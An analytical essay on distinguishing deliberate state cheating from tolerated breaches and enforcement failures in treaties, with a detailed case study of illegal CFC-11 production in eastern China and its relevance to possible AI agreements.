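# Deliberate state cheating and weak enforcement against private actors in treaty breaches

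## Ordered breaches, tolerated breaches and failures to enforce

States sign treaties, but companies, provinces and private individuals do much of what treaties regulate. When one of them breaks the rules, the government that signed may have ordered the violation, knowingly allowed it, or tried and failed to stop it. Other governments usually see the violation long before they learn which of these happened. This problem matters for proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence, which would bind governments, while private companies train most of the leading models and own most of the computers that run them.

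Suppose that a treaty bans a refrigerant gas, and that a monitoring station downwind of a chemical plant detects the gas two years after the ban. Scientists can use the readings and a model of the winds to estimate how much gas was released and roughly where. They know that somebody is making it, but the readings would be the same in three different cases. The ministry of industry may have told the plant to keep one production line open for the army. Officials may have given no such order, but ignored an inspector's report about the line because the town had no other large employer. Or the environment ministry may have raided the plant twice and found the line shut down both times because a clerk had phoned ahead.

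An *ordered breach* is a violation that the central government directed or planned, whoever carried it out. A *tolerated breach* is a violation by others that the central government knew about and could have curbed but chose not to. An *enforcement failure* is a violation by others that the central government tried but failed to stop, or would have tried to stop if it had known. These others may be provinces, state-owned firms or private actors. Private actors are firms, dealers, contractors or individuals that are not organs of the state.

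These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Almost any government could close almost any factory if it accepted enough expense and disruption, so judging whether it "could have curbed" a breach means weighing those burdens as well as its power. A minister who deliberately avoids reading inspectors' reports knows less than one who reads them, but that ignorance should not count in the minister's favour. Parts of a central government also rarely share the same aims and knowledge. The army may have wanted the gas while the foreign ministry, which negotiated the treaty, knew nothing about it.

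Outsiders who misjudge why a breach happened will choose the wrong response. A threat of trade sanctions may persuade a government that ordered a breach to stop, but it does much less to change the behavior of one with forty inspectors for ten thousand plants. Money for more inspectors helps a government that has too few, but it gives a government that ordered the breach extra funds and no reason to stop.

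### Unwilling or unable

Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with party figures, domestic agencies and interest groups. An agreement has to survive at both. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic process that an agreement needs for its endorsement or implementation, not only a vote in parliament. Ratification fails, for example, if labour unions withhold cooperation from an austerity programme that their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. By this definition, the owner of the gas plant also has a small say in whether an agreement is ratified.

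Putnam distinguishes between voluntary and involuntary defection. Voluntary defection is the ordinary cheating of game theory, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so and nobody can enforce the contract. In involuntary defection, a government breaks a promise because it lacks the support at home to keep it. Putnam's example is the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, where American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. The risk of involuntary defection grows as fewer possible agreements would win enough support at home. Putnam calls the set of all such agreements the "win-set".

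An ordered breach is a voluntary defection, while an enforcement failure is involuntary. A tolerated breach is also voluntary, but it looks involuntary from abroad, and a government has good reason to keep it looking that way. Putnam noted that a strategic negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, and that neither the other side nor outside analysts may be able to tell. A leader who can point to a stubborn legislature gets better terms before signature and an excuse for non-performance afterward.

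Governments have some protection against false pleas of weakness from their treaty partners. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices, and the other leaders spent much of the negotiation on whether he could deliver. The Americans tried to persuade them that domestic politics limited what he could promise, but that he could keep the promise he was making. A government that has given such an assurance can less easily claim later that it was too weak to comply. Putnam also thought reputation would restrain false pleas, though he left open how far a government's reputation affects that of its negotiators, or theirs affects the government's.

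In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their agreements most of the time and that deliberate cheating is the exception. They traced most non-compliance to three causes. First, treaty language is ambiguous, so parties can disagree in good faith about whether, say, a ban on a gas covers gas that a factory makes and uses up on the same site. Second, many governments lack the staff, money or technical knowledge to carry out what they signed. Third, regulatory treaties require social and economic changes that take years, so parties will fall short in the meantime, sometimes because of events that nobody foresaw. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. They argued that punishment is costly and that, in practice, only strong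 states can impose it on weak ones.

If they are right, an outsider who knows nothing else about a breach should presume an enforcement failure.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but argued that this proves little about cooperation. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music programmes do harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states avoid signing treaties they expect to violate, so high compliance may mean only that most treaties require little. The quantity to watch is what they call a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from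 what they would have done without it.

Their worked example shows why depth and punishment go together. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to cut them equally. Each gains from the agreement, and each would gain still more, for one period, by cheating while the other complied. Call that one-period temptation G. Call the benefit per period of having the treaty B, and let δ stand for the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. If the injured side responds to cheating by dropping the treaty for T periods, cheating does not pay so long as

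G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Deeper tariff cuts raise both G and B, but G rises faster, so the punishment must last longer (a larger T). With δ at 0.95, a 5 percent cut needs only two periods of punishment, while a cut of about 37 percent needs permanent punishment. Because distant losses count for little, no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut.

The historical cases that Downs and colleagues cite vary in strength. They offer good evidence that many treaties are shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans had none under construction. They also offer good evidence of deliberate cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the most ambitious arms control agreement of its day, Japan launched a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced, which neither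 ambiguity nor a shortage of inspectors can explain. The fisheries cases, however, show governments tolerating breaches by private actors. Eleven international commissions set rules for fishing fleets, and compliance was poor. The rich countries that were often the worst offenders could have afforded to monitor their boats, but saw little reason to press their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the rules.

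Oil tankers are the most instructive case for private actors. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. This was partly because violations were easier to see, as Downs and colleagues concede. But the penalty also fell directly on the shipowner, in a foreign port, so it no longer mattered much whether the government whose flag the ship flew was lax, complicit or overstretched.

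These cases were chosen as counterexamples, so they do not show how common each kind of breach is. The tariff model also treats each state as a single player that decides whether to cheat, so it cannot represent a government whose factories ignore its rules. Punishing such a government may give it a stronger motive to build up its inspectorate, but that will still take years.

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 is a direct test of the Chayes explanations. It set 2010 ceilings on four air pollutants, mostly for European countries, and several parties exceeded theirs. The text was clear (Germany's ceiling for nitrogen oxides, for example, was 1,081 thousand tonnes) and the parties never disputed its meaning, so ambiguity does not explain the breaches. Lack of time does not explain them either, since the parties had about a decade to comply, and unforeseen developments account for only a small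 part of the shortfall. More capable governments did not comply better. Norway, which is rich and well run, was among the countries that exceeded their ceilings. In some of the statistical models, more capable governments did worse, perhaps because greater capacity lets a state either protect the environment more or pollute it more, depending on its intentions.

Lack of capacity remains a plausible explanation for weak enforcement in a country with few inspectors, because evidence from one treaty among mostly prosperous states cannot settle the question there. But a rich, well-organised government that says it could not enforce a clear rule, after ten years' notice, should have to show what it tried.

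### Whose act it is in law

Lawyers first ask whose act the breach was, and only afterwards, if at all, who wanted it. The rules for deciding whether an act counts as the state's own, known as rules of attribution, are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Lawyers generally regard its articles, which are not a treaty, as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

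A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Motive is not part of this test. Some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, require intent, but otherwise "it is only the act of a State that matters", in the words of the International Law Commission. A government also cannot plead its own constitution or statutes in defence (Article 3).

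Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including legislatures, courts, ministries and police forces, at every level down to the village mayor. If a provincial bureau licensed the gas plant, the licence is an act of the state. In 1951 a Franco-Italian commission applied the rule to a decree of the region of Sicily and held Italy responsible for carrying out its peace treaty there, whatever autonomy Italian law gave the island. The result is the same where a federal constitution gives the federal government no power to make a province obey, unless the treaty contains a clause limiting that government's obligations.

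Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided that they act in their official capacity. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had used the status and means that their rank gave them. Spain had explained the reason for such a rule in 1898. Without it, governments could freely authorise abuses, since outsiders could seldom prove whether an agent had acted on orders. Putnam described the same difficulty ninety years later. The rule deals with it by making motive irrelevant to responsibility where outsiders cannot observe it.

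Article 5 extends attribution to bodies that are not state organs but hold delegated public powers. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police. Only the company's policing, and not its ticket sales, counts as an act of the state. If the government in the invented case had put a private laboratory in charge of certifying that plants were free of the gas, issuing a false certificate would also count as an act of the state.

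Under Article 8, private actors' conduct is the state's if, in breaking the rule, they acted on its instructions, under its direction or under its control. For armed groups, the International Court of Justice has required "effective control" of the particular operation. State ownership of a firm is not enough. When an Iranian state oil company seized an American contractor's property, the tribunal that heard the claim declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. Instructions can be informal. Trade panels have treated a Japanese ministry's informal "administrative guidance" to industry as government conduct, and the International Law Commission agrees that the guidance is plainly the state's.

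Finally, under Article 11, conduct that was not a state's own when it happened is attributed to the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. Praising the conduct or admitting that it occurred is not enough.

The standard example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, which the International Court of Justice ruled on in 1980. On 4 November 1979 a crowd of militants overran the embassy and took its staff hostage. The Court did not find that they had acted for the Iranian state, so the attack itself was private conduct. Iran still breached its treaty obligations to protect the embassy, because its authorities knew of their duty, knew from the embassy's calls for help that the need was urgent, had the means to act, and did nothing. These findings closely match the definition of a tolerated breach. On 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay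 where they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. The Court held that this approval, and the decision to prolong the occupation, turned the continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages into "acts of that State".

### The duty to restrain others

Conduct that falls outside these rules is private. A state is not responsible for private conduct itself unless a treaty makes it responsible, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does. But it is responsible for its own failure to act. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by those under its jurisdiction. A government that did what it reasonably could has met this duty, even if the harm occurred.

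After gunmen murdered members of a border commission on Greek soil in 1923, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the culprits. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters. The Court relied on the fact that Albania must have known of the mines and warned nobody, and did not need to find that Albania had laid them.

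The effort a state owes depends on the rule in question, and the International Law Commission deliberately set no general standard. The fullest recent treatment is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on the obligations of states in respect of climate change. Private companies produce much of the world's greenhouse gas, and some governments had argued that this made attribution hard. The Court answered that the wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emission itself, and that a state may be responsible if, for example, it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. A claimant therefore does not need to show that an oil company acted for the state. The Court added that governments must monitor and enforce their rules as well as adopt them, and that the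 diligence required varies with a state's means.

This advisory opinion is not binding and concerns the climate. But the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm is part of general customary law, so the opinion's reasoning can apply to other hazards that private firms create. It also puts the argument about capacity in legal terms, since forty inspectors may be enough for a poor state to count as diligent but not for a rich one.

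A state's legal responsibility for a breach does not always depend on its motive. Suppose that a gas plant belongs to a provincial bureau, which has run it at night although the national government has ordered it shut three times. Politically, this is an enforcement failure by a government acting in good faith, but in law the production is the state's own act, despite the three orders. Now suppose that the plant is private, and that the national government has known about it for years and benefits from the tax revenue. This is a cynically tolerated breach, but the production is not the state's act. An accuser has to show that the state had a duty to restrain the plant and failed to meet it, which means proving what officials knew and what they could have done.

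A government that tried to prevent a breach may be easier to hold responsible than one that quietly tolerated it. A finding of state responsibility therefore does not show that the central government cheated deliberately, and a failure to attribute the conduct to the state does not rule that out.

### Five questions for the evidence

Neither the measurement nor the legal label shows whether a state ordered a breach, tolerated it or failed to enforce the rules, so the evidence has to come from inside the country. Five questions help to sort that evidence: who gave instructions, what the central government knew and when, who gained, who concealed the breach, and what happened after the breach was exposed.

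An ordered breach is one that the central government instructed. The instruction may be a written command, a production quota that a plant can meet only by breaking the ban, or a budget line for the forbidden product. An order from a provincial governor makes the state legally responsible for the act but does not make the act national policy. The lack of a written order proves little, because officials who plan a breach have good reason to give instructions by telephone.

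Toleration differs from failure to enforce in that the government knows about the breach, so the classification depends largely on when it found out. Until the central government learns of the gas plant, its inaction is at worst a failure of inspection. Once an inspector's report reaches the ministry, or a foreign government hands over the plant's address, each further month without action counts towards toleration. The kind of breach can thus change while the conduct stays the same, as it did in Tehran. The scale of a breach is indirect evidence of knowledge. The International Law Commission observes that if misconduct by officials is systematic or recurrent, the state knew or ought to have known about it. The inference is weaker for a private firm that is hiding from officials, but it grows stronger as the number of plants increases.

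Who gains from a breach can indicate whether the government ordered it. An oversized warship is useful only to a navy, so an order is the natural explanation. Cheap refrigerant benefits a plant owner, and perhaps a town that depends on the plant, while the central government gains little and faces a diplomatic dispute. That pattern suggests a failure to enforce, or toleration by lower-level officials. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government can profit from a breach it did not order, or lose from one it ordered if it misjudged the odds of discovery.

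Whom a breach is hidden from helps show whether the state was behind it. A plant that runs at night, keeps false books and posts a lookout for its own country's inspectors is hiding from its own government, which a firm acting on orders has no need to do. If the ministry instead turns foreign inspectors away or falsifies the national figures, the central government is protecting the breach. Ministries also hide failures that merely embarrass them, however, so this concealment doesn't prove that the state intended the breach. Figures falsified in the months before outsiders noticed are stronger evidence of intent than a clumsy denial in the week after.

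Exposing a breach is the nearest thing to an experiment, because the government can no longer claim ignorance and outsiders can watch what it does next. A government that had been trying to enforce the ban will usually want the help and will ask for the data, close plants, prosecute owners and pay for more inspectors. One that had tolerated the breach may deny it, impose a trivial fine, or wait for attention to move on. But a guilty government knows how an innocent one would act, and staging a single well-publicised trial takes little effort. Prosecutions should therefore count for less than whether production stops, which outsiders can check by returning to the monitoring station to see whether the readings fall.

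## Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China

Some chemical workshops in eastern China closely resembled the imagined refrigerant plant. They kept making trichlorofluoromethane, or CFC-11, after a treaty had banned it. Manufacturers once used CFC-11 as a refrigerant and as a blowing agent, which expands plastic into insulating foam. When the gas escapes, it drifts up to the stratosphere, where sunlight frees its chlorine, which destroys ozone. It also warms the climate nearly 5,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

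China joined the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty from 1987, in 1991. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries, including China, by 2010. The main exception is for CFCs that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. China's environment ministry said the country had "completely stopped" producing and using CFCs as of 1 January 2010 (quoted in Yoshimoto, 2018).

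The Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption, and each government must ensure that its country stays within the limit. A private workshop that makes CFC-11 therefore puts China over its limit, even if the government doesn't know the workshop exists. An accuser can prove the breach without attributing the workshop's conduct to the state, but that proof doesn't show whether the government ordered the production, tolerated it or failed to stop it.

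### The price motive

Zhang Wenbo owned a refrigerator factory in the town of Xingfu, Shandong province. In June 2018 he told reporters that foam makers could choose between a cheap agent that harmed the environment and an expensive one that did less harm. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," he said. "That's how we survived" (The New York Times, *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*).

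HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute for CFC-11 in foam, also damages the ozone layer, though less, so the Protocol is phasing it out too. Supplies were first restricted in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions began to rise. Shao Changying, an environment official in Shandong, wrote in 2017 that the surging price of HCFC-141b had pushed some foam makers back to black-market CFC-11. The government was also demanding better-insulated buildings, which required more foam. Safer blowing agents existed, but many small firms did not know of them or would not pay to convert their equipment.

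One company representative put the price difference at 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, and several companies said CFC-11 also made better foam. The same report puts fines at 5,000 to 1 million yuan. A firm that expected few inspections could treat a fine near the bottom of that range as an ordinary cost.

### From a global anomaly to two provinces

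Even with perfect compliance, old foam and refrigerators would have kept leaking CFC-11 after 2010. As that stock ran down, the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline slowed at the remote stations of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

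The step from concentrations to emissions is bookkeeping. Let B be the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, ΔB its change over a year, and τ the average lifetime of the gas, which Montzka and colleagues took to be 57.5 years. Emissions E are then

E = B/τ + ΔB

In the 2000s, the atmosphere destroyed about 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, but the total amount in it fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have added about 50,000. By 2016, destruction was slightly lower, but the total was falling by only about 25,000 tonnes a year. In their full calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000.

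Changes in the winds could account for part of this rise by altering how fast air reaches the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down. Simulations with real weather suggested that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half the estimate, but wind changes could not explain the whole rise. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, so higher emissions widen the gap between northern and southern concentrations. The measured gap had grown by half, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced. Leaks from old foam were also a poor explanation, since the fraction leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. One clue to the location came from Hawaii. After 2012, autumn air there that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large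 quantities.

Reporters and campaigners then investigated on the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit group that specialises in undercover work, obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they were using CFC-11. Executives described the practice as common, and EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) calculated that use on the scale they reported could explain most of the new emissions. The executives were admitting to crimes, which makes their statements about their own firms credible, but the statements are weaker evidence about the whole industry because the 18 companies were not a random sample and people who break the law like to think that everyone does. EIA later had a laboratory test foam from some of the firms, which confirmed that it contained CFC-11.

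In May 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park located much of the source. The team used measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma, both a few hundred miles from the Chinese coast. Instruments at both stations analyse the air every few hours. Air from the open ocean gives a steady background reading, and a plume from an industrial region appears as a spike above it. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team write that the spikes had grown since 2013, while most stations in Europe and North America showed the expected decline.

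A spike does not reveal its origin, so the team combined the readings with weather records. A computer model traces each parcel of air back over the preceding days and works out which land it crossed. Repeating this for thousands of readings shows how strongly emissions from each square of the map would affect each reading. In symbols,

y = Hx + b

where y is the list of readings, b the background, x the unknown emissions from each square, and H the table of sensitivities from the wind model. The researchers start from a rough guess at x and adjust it until the predicted readings match the real ones, without straying further from the guess than the data justify. Errors in the winds and gaps in coverage set the uncertainty. The team ran four such models, and all four agreed.

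Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) reports that researchers estimated CFC-11 emissions from eastern China at about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 13,400 in 2014–2017, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase of 7,000 tonnes accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, which the researchers estimated at 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year. The remaining 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes have no known source. *Study Pinpoints Source of Banned Gas That Saps Ozone Layer* (Fountain and Buckley, 2019) reports that the researchers found no significant rise in North Korea, which had been a suspect.

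The missing share could come from elsewhere in China, since the two stations pick up emissions from an area that holds only about a third of the country's population. It could also come from India, Russia, Africa or South America, where monitoring is sparse or absent. The team wrote that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. The method also depends on the gas lasting for decades and having few other sources. Inspectors looking for hidden computing sites would not have that advantage.

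Monitoring coverage has since improved. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses measurements from two sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from Zhejiang and its neighbours. By 2024 researchers were also frequently measuring CFC-12, another banned refrigerant, at three stations in China, and their readings support the view that the country has phased out CFC-12.

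### Inspections and denials

The Chinese government promised a crackdown but denied that there was much illegal production or use of CFC-11. In August 2018 the ministry announced national inspections of foam makers, saying it would send its own inspectors and also "ask local authorities to conduct self-checks" (Reuters, 2018). In the second half of that year officials checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the raw materials of ten. They destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas.

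A day after the 2019 study appeared, a centre under the ministry said that significant consumption of CFC-11 in China was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily). The centre relied on the inspections and on a calculation by the foam industry's association, which found that sales of legal agents from 2011 to 2017 matched the amount of foam produced. That calculation depends on the accuracy of the industry's records. One factory had told EIA that it kept a stock of the legal agent "just for show", and another company's representative said that CFC-11 mixtures could be exported labelled as HCFC-141b.

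The ministry nevertheless ran a second round of inspections from June to August 2019, sending teams to 11 key provinces. They inspected 656 enterprises, found 16 using CFC-11 and demolished a production site, according to EIA's *Major Climate Win*. The share of inspected firms caught rose from under 1 percent to over 2 percent, though the ministry had targeted this round at the places where violations were most likely. It also sent supervisors to all 16 of the country's producers of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and installed systems to track their output in real time. Six new laboratories would test foam for banned gases.

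One of the users the teams caught was Minghe, an insulation company in Huzhou. An unannounced inspection found that it had bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case* reports that a court jailed its head and fined the company 700,000 yuan. The authorities also recovered more than 1.4 million yuan in profit and arrested four suppliers from three other provinces. The case was the first successful prosecution for illegal use, although courts in Shandong had already convicted two people in the trade by 2015.

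All these seizures were tiny compared with the quantities in the air. The University of Bristol, where Rigby works, also noted this in 2021, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. Inspectors may have missed the large producers, or those producers may have closed before inspectors arrived.

### A fall that began before the exposure

Two studies published in February 2021, one led by Park and the other by Montzka, found that CFC-11 emissions had dropped. Global emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to 52,000 in 2019, Science News reported. Eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 less than its annual emissions in 2014–2017. The new analysis estimated the region's emissions in 2008–2012 at 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes a year, so the whole increase had gone by 2019. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global fall.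 The fall came before 2020, so the pandemic did not cause it.

Some illegal production may have continued. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* notes that a United Nations technical assessment had estimated leaks from old foam and other products at about one-third of the emissions measured in 2019. Old foam may instead leak more than the assessment assumed, and no measurement yet distinguishes between the two explanations.

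Production of CFC-11 in eastern China seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018. Part of that decline probably came before scientists exposed the breach in May 2018, although the fall in emissions is usually attributed to China's subsequent crackdown. The evidence comes from two other gases, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12 forms in the same reaction, so both leak where CFC-11 is made, while CFC-11 also leaks later, when factories use it to blow foam. In eastern China, emissions of both gases were higher than expected after 2013 and fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did.

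Chinese officials were already acting by then. Shandong had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015. Zhang said that officials first told him about the damage to the atmosphere in 2017. In January 2018, the government tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride. The exposure cannot have caused any of this unless officials heard about the anomaly early. Montzka had presented it at two scientific meetings in 2016, but it is unknown whether anyone in Beijing took notice.

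The exposure can explain the scale of the later effort, including the national inspections and tracking systems. These may have ended a trade that was already shrinking, or kept it from returning. That is a smaller achievement for outside monitoring than the usual account suggests. The timing also counts in Beijing's favour, because a government that acts before anyone abroad has complained is unlikely to be acting for show.

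### Lax officials or protectors

Many of the people involved described simple neglect. "The government doesn't check," a chemical salesman in Shanghai told The New York Times, and Zhang said the same of his own town. Xingfu had around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. The CFC-11 producers were even harder to find, because some had no registration or even a name, and some moved regularly.

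Others said that local officials protected illegal producers. According to Cooling Post, a company representative told EIA that local officers phoned him before the city environment bureau's inspections so that he could close the factory, and that his workers then hid. Avipsa Mahapatra, who led EIA's climate campaign, said in Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* that people at several businesses had boasted of such warnings. A manager at a legitimate chemical company said that local governments turned a blind eye because there was money to be made.

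Production on this scale may not have needed protection from senior officials. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10 percent of the gas escapes during production and another 17 to 50 percent during foam blowing. At those rates, extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year would require roughly 13,000 to 35,000 tonnes of production. One illegal plant that officials shut in 2012 had made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months, so ten to thirty plants of that size could have supplied the whole amount. Shandong's closure of 15 illegal makers in about two years suggests that many could exist at once without anyone in Beijing arranging it, since each would need only a few careless or corrupt local officials.

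The central government was itself at fault for failing to control the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and it cannot blame the number of workshops. A tonne of CFC-11 takes about 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so the workshops needed perhaps 14,000 to 39,000 tonnes of it a year. Carbon tetrachloride is also a controlled substance, and only 16 enterprises in China produced it. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* found that emissions of the chemical from eastern China did not fall between 2009 and 2016, despite the ban on most uses, and that a new source or sources appeared in Shandong after 2012. Although no ministry can watch every foam factory in China, this one could have monitored 16 chemical producers, and it did not track their output in real time until 2019.

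### The treaty's response

Under the Protocol's non-compliance procedure, a government can report its own breach, or another government or the treaty's secretariat can raise it. A committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the offender's treaty privileges. The order of these measures reflects the managerial view that most breaches come from incapacity. In practice the system relies heavily on governments to report themselves, as EIA complained, and they can't report production they haven't found.

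In 2018 the parties would not consider punitive steps until someone had independently verified EIA's findings, UPI reported. Over the next two years negotiators disagreed about whether to focus on accountability for the illegal production or on improving the treaty's institutions. They commissioned technical reports and left a wider institutional review unfinished. This mild response did little harm because emissions were falling by then, but it means the case does not show whether threats would have worked on a government less willing to act.

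### HFC-23 and American smuggling

HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant, HCFC-22, and warms the climate far more than CFC-11 does. Factories can burn it, and the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol requires its parties to destroy it as far as practicable from 2020. China joined the amendment in 2021; before that, it had promised to destroy the gas only as domestic policy. World emissions reached a record in 2018, although the destruction that China and India had reported should have almost eliminated them by then. Readings from Gosan suggest that a substantial part of the excess came from eastern China.

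Workshops that move from place to place cannot explain this, because HCFC-22 comes from large plants that the government licenses and collects figures from. Either some plants destroyed less than they reported, or there is a source that nobody counts. If plants misreported, Beijing has much less excuse than it had over CFC-11. The ministry could have checked their figures with a meter on the incinerator, though wrong figures would not prove that it knew they were wrong.

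The United States had its own black market in CFCs in the 1990s. It taxed them heavily and then stopped making them at the end of 1995, while millions of older cars still needed CFC-12 for their air conditioning. Developing countries could legally produce CFC-12 until 2010, so it was much cheaper there than in the United States. Smugglers often labelled new gas as recycled, because recycled gas could still be imported legally. The Protocol counts imports towards a country's consumption, so the smuggled gas counted against the American limit just as the workshops' output counted against China's.

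The US government had no reason to want the smuggling, since it lost tax on every cylinder, and customs officers and federal prosecutors pursued the traders for years. Enforcement still failed in a rich country with a capable bureaucracy, which weakens any argument that a black market in China must have had the central government's approval. However, the US government was trying to stop small cylinders at its borders, while in China chemical plants operated inside the country for months at a time.

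### The five questions

No order from Beijing or any province has come to light, and the pattern of use also suggests there was none. A company representative told EIA that only large, prominent firms such as the appliance maker Haier used the legal blowing agent. A government trying to give its industry cheap foam would be unlikely to leave out its leading manufacturers.

The central government knew of individual cases early. The ministry's count, given in Hou, includes 14 CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized. By 2016 an environment office in Shandong was describing "quite vigorous" illegal production, and Shao reported in 2017 that large volumes were still going into foam. It is not known whether these reports reached the ministry, but the controls of January 2018 suggest that somebody there understood the problem. If the central government tolerated the breach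 at all, it most likely did so from about 2015 to 2017, when evidence was accumulating in Shandong and the supply of carbon tetrachloride was still poorly monitored.

The money went to small firms and their suppliers. At 1,000 yuan a tonne, Minghe would have saved about 850,000 yuan, or some $120,000, on its 849.5 tonnes over three years. That might keep a small company in business, but it would be a poor return for a government risking its standing in a treaty it had spent two decades implementing. Local officials may have had more to gain, in taxes, jobs or bribes.

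Firms mostly hid the trade from China's own inspectors, as firms do when they lack official permission. Local officers who phoned ahead were also hiding it from their superiors. The ministry's claim that large-scale use was "impossible" came after the exposure, so it may reflect embarrassment more than complicity. Within about three months, the ministry's own teams had found a single company that had used ten times as much CFC-11 as China had seized in eight years.

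The readings fell after the exposure and stayed down through 2019, which matters more than the demolitions or the jail sentence. The evidence points to an enforcement failure by the central government, made worse by local officials who tolerated the trade or profited from it. The main reason for doubt is that the plants behind most of the gas have never been publicly identified, so nobody outside China can say who owned or might have protected them.

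## Chinese missile and nuclear exports, from state sales to private dealers

No order from Beijing has surfaced behind the CFC-11 workshops, but China's weapons exports began with a government order. In late 1979 the State Council, China's cabinet, told its ministries to start selling surplus goods abroad because the country could not afford its modernisation plans. State companies led the trade for about the next fifteen years. Private dealers have driven it since, and the dispute about China's role has shifted from what the government ordered to what it lets happen.

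### Sales on the government's orders

A 1983 American intelligence estimate described the State Council's direction of nuclear exports. It found that China had been exporting nuclear materials since 1981 "mainly to earn hard currency", according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. These exports lacked safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons.

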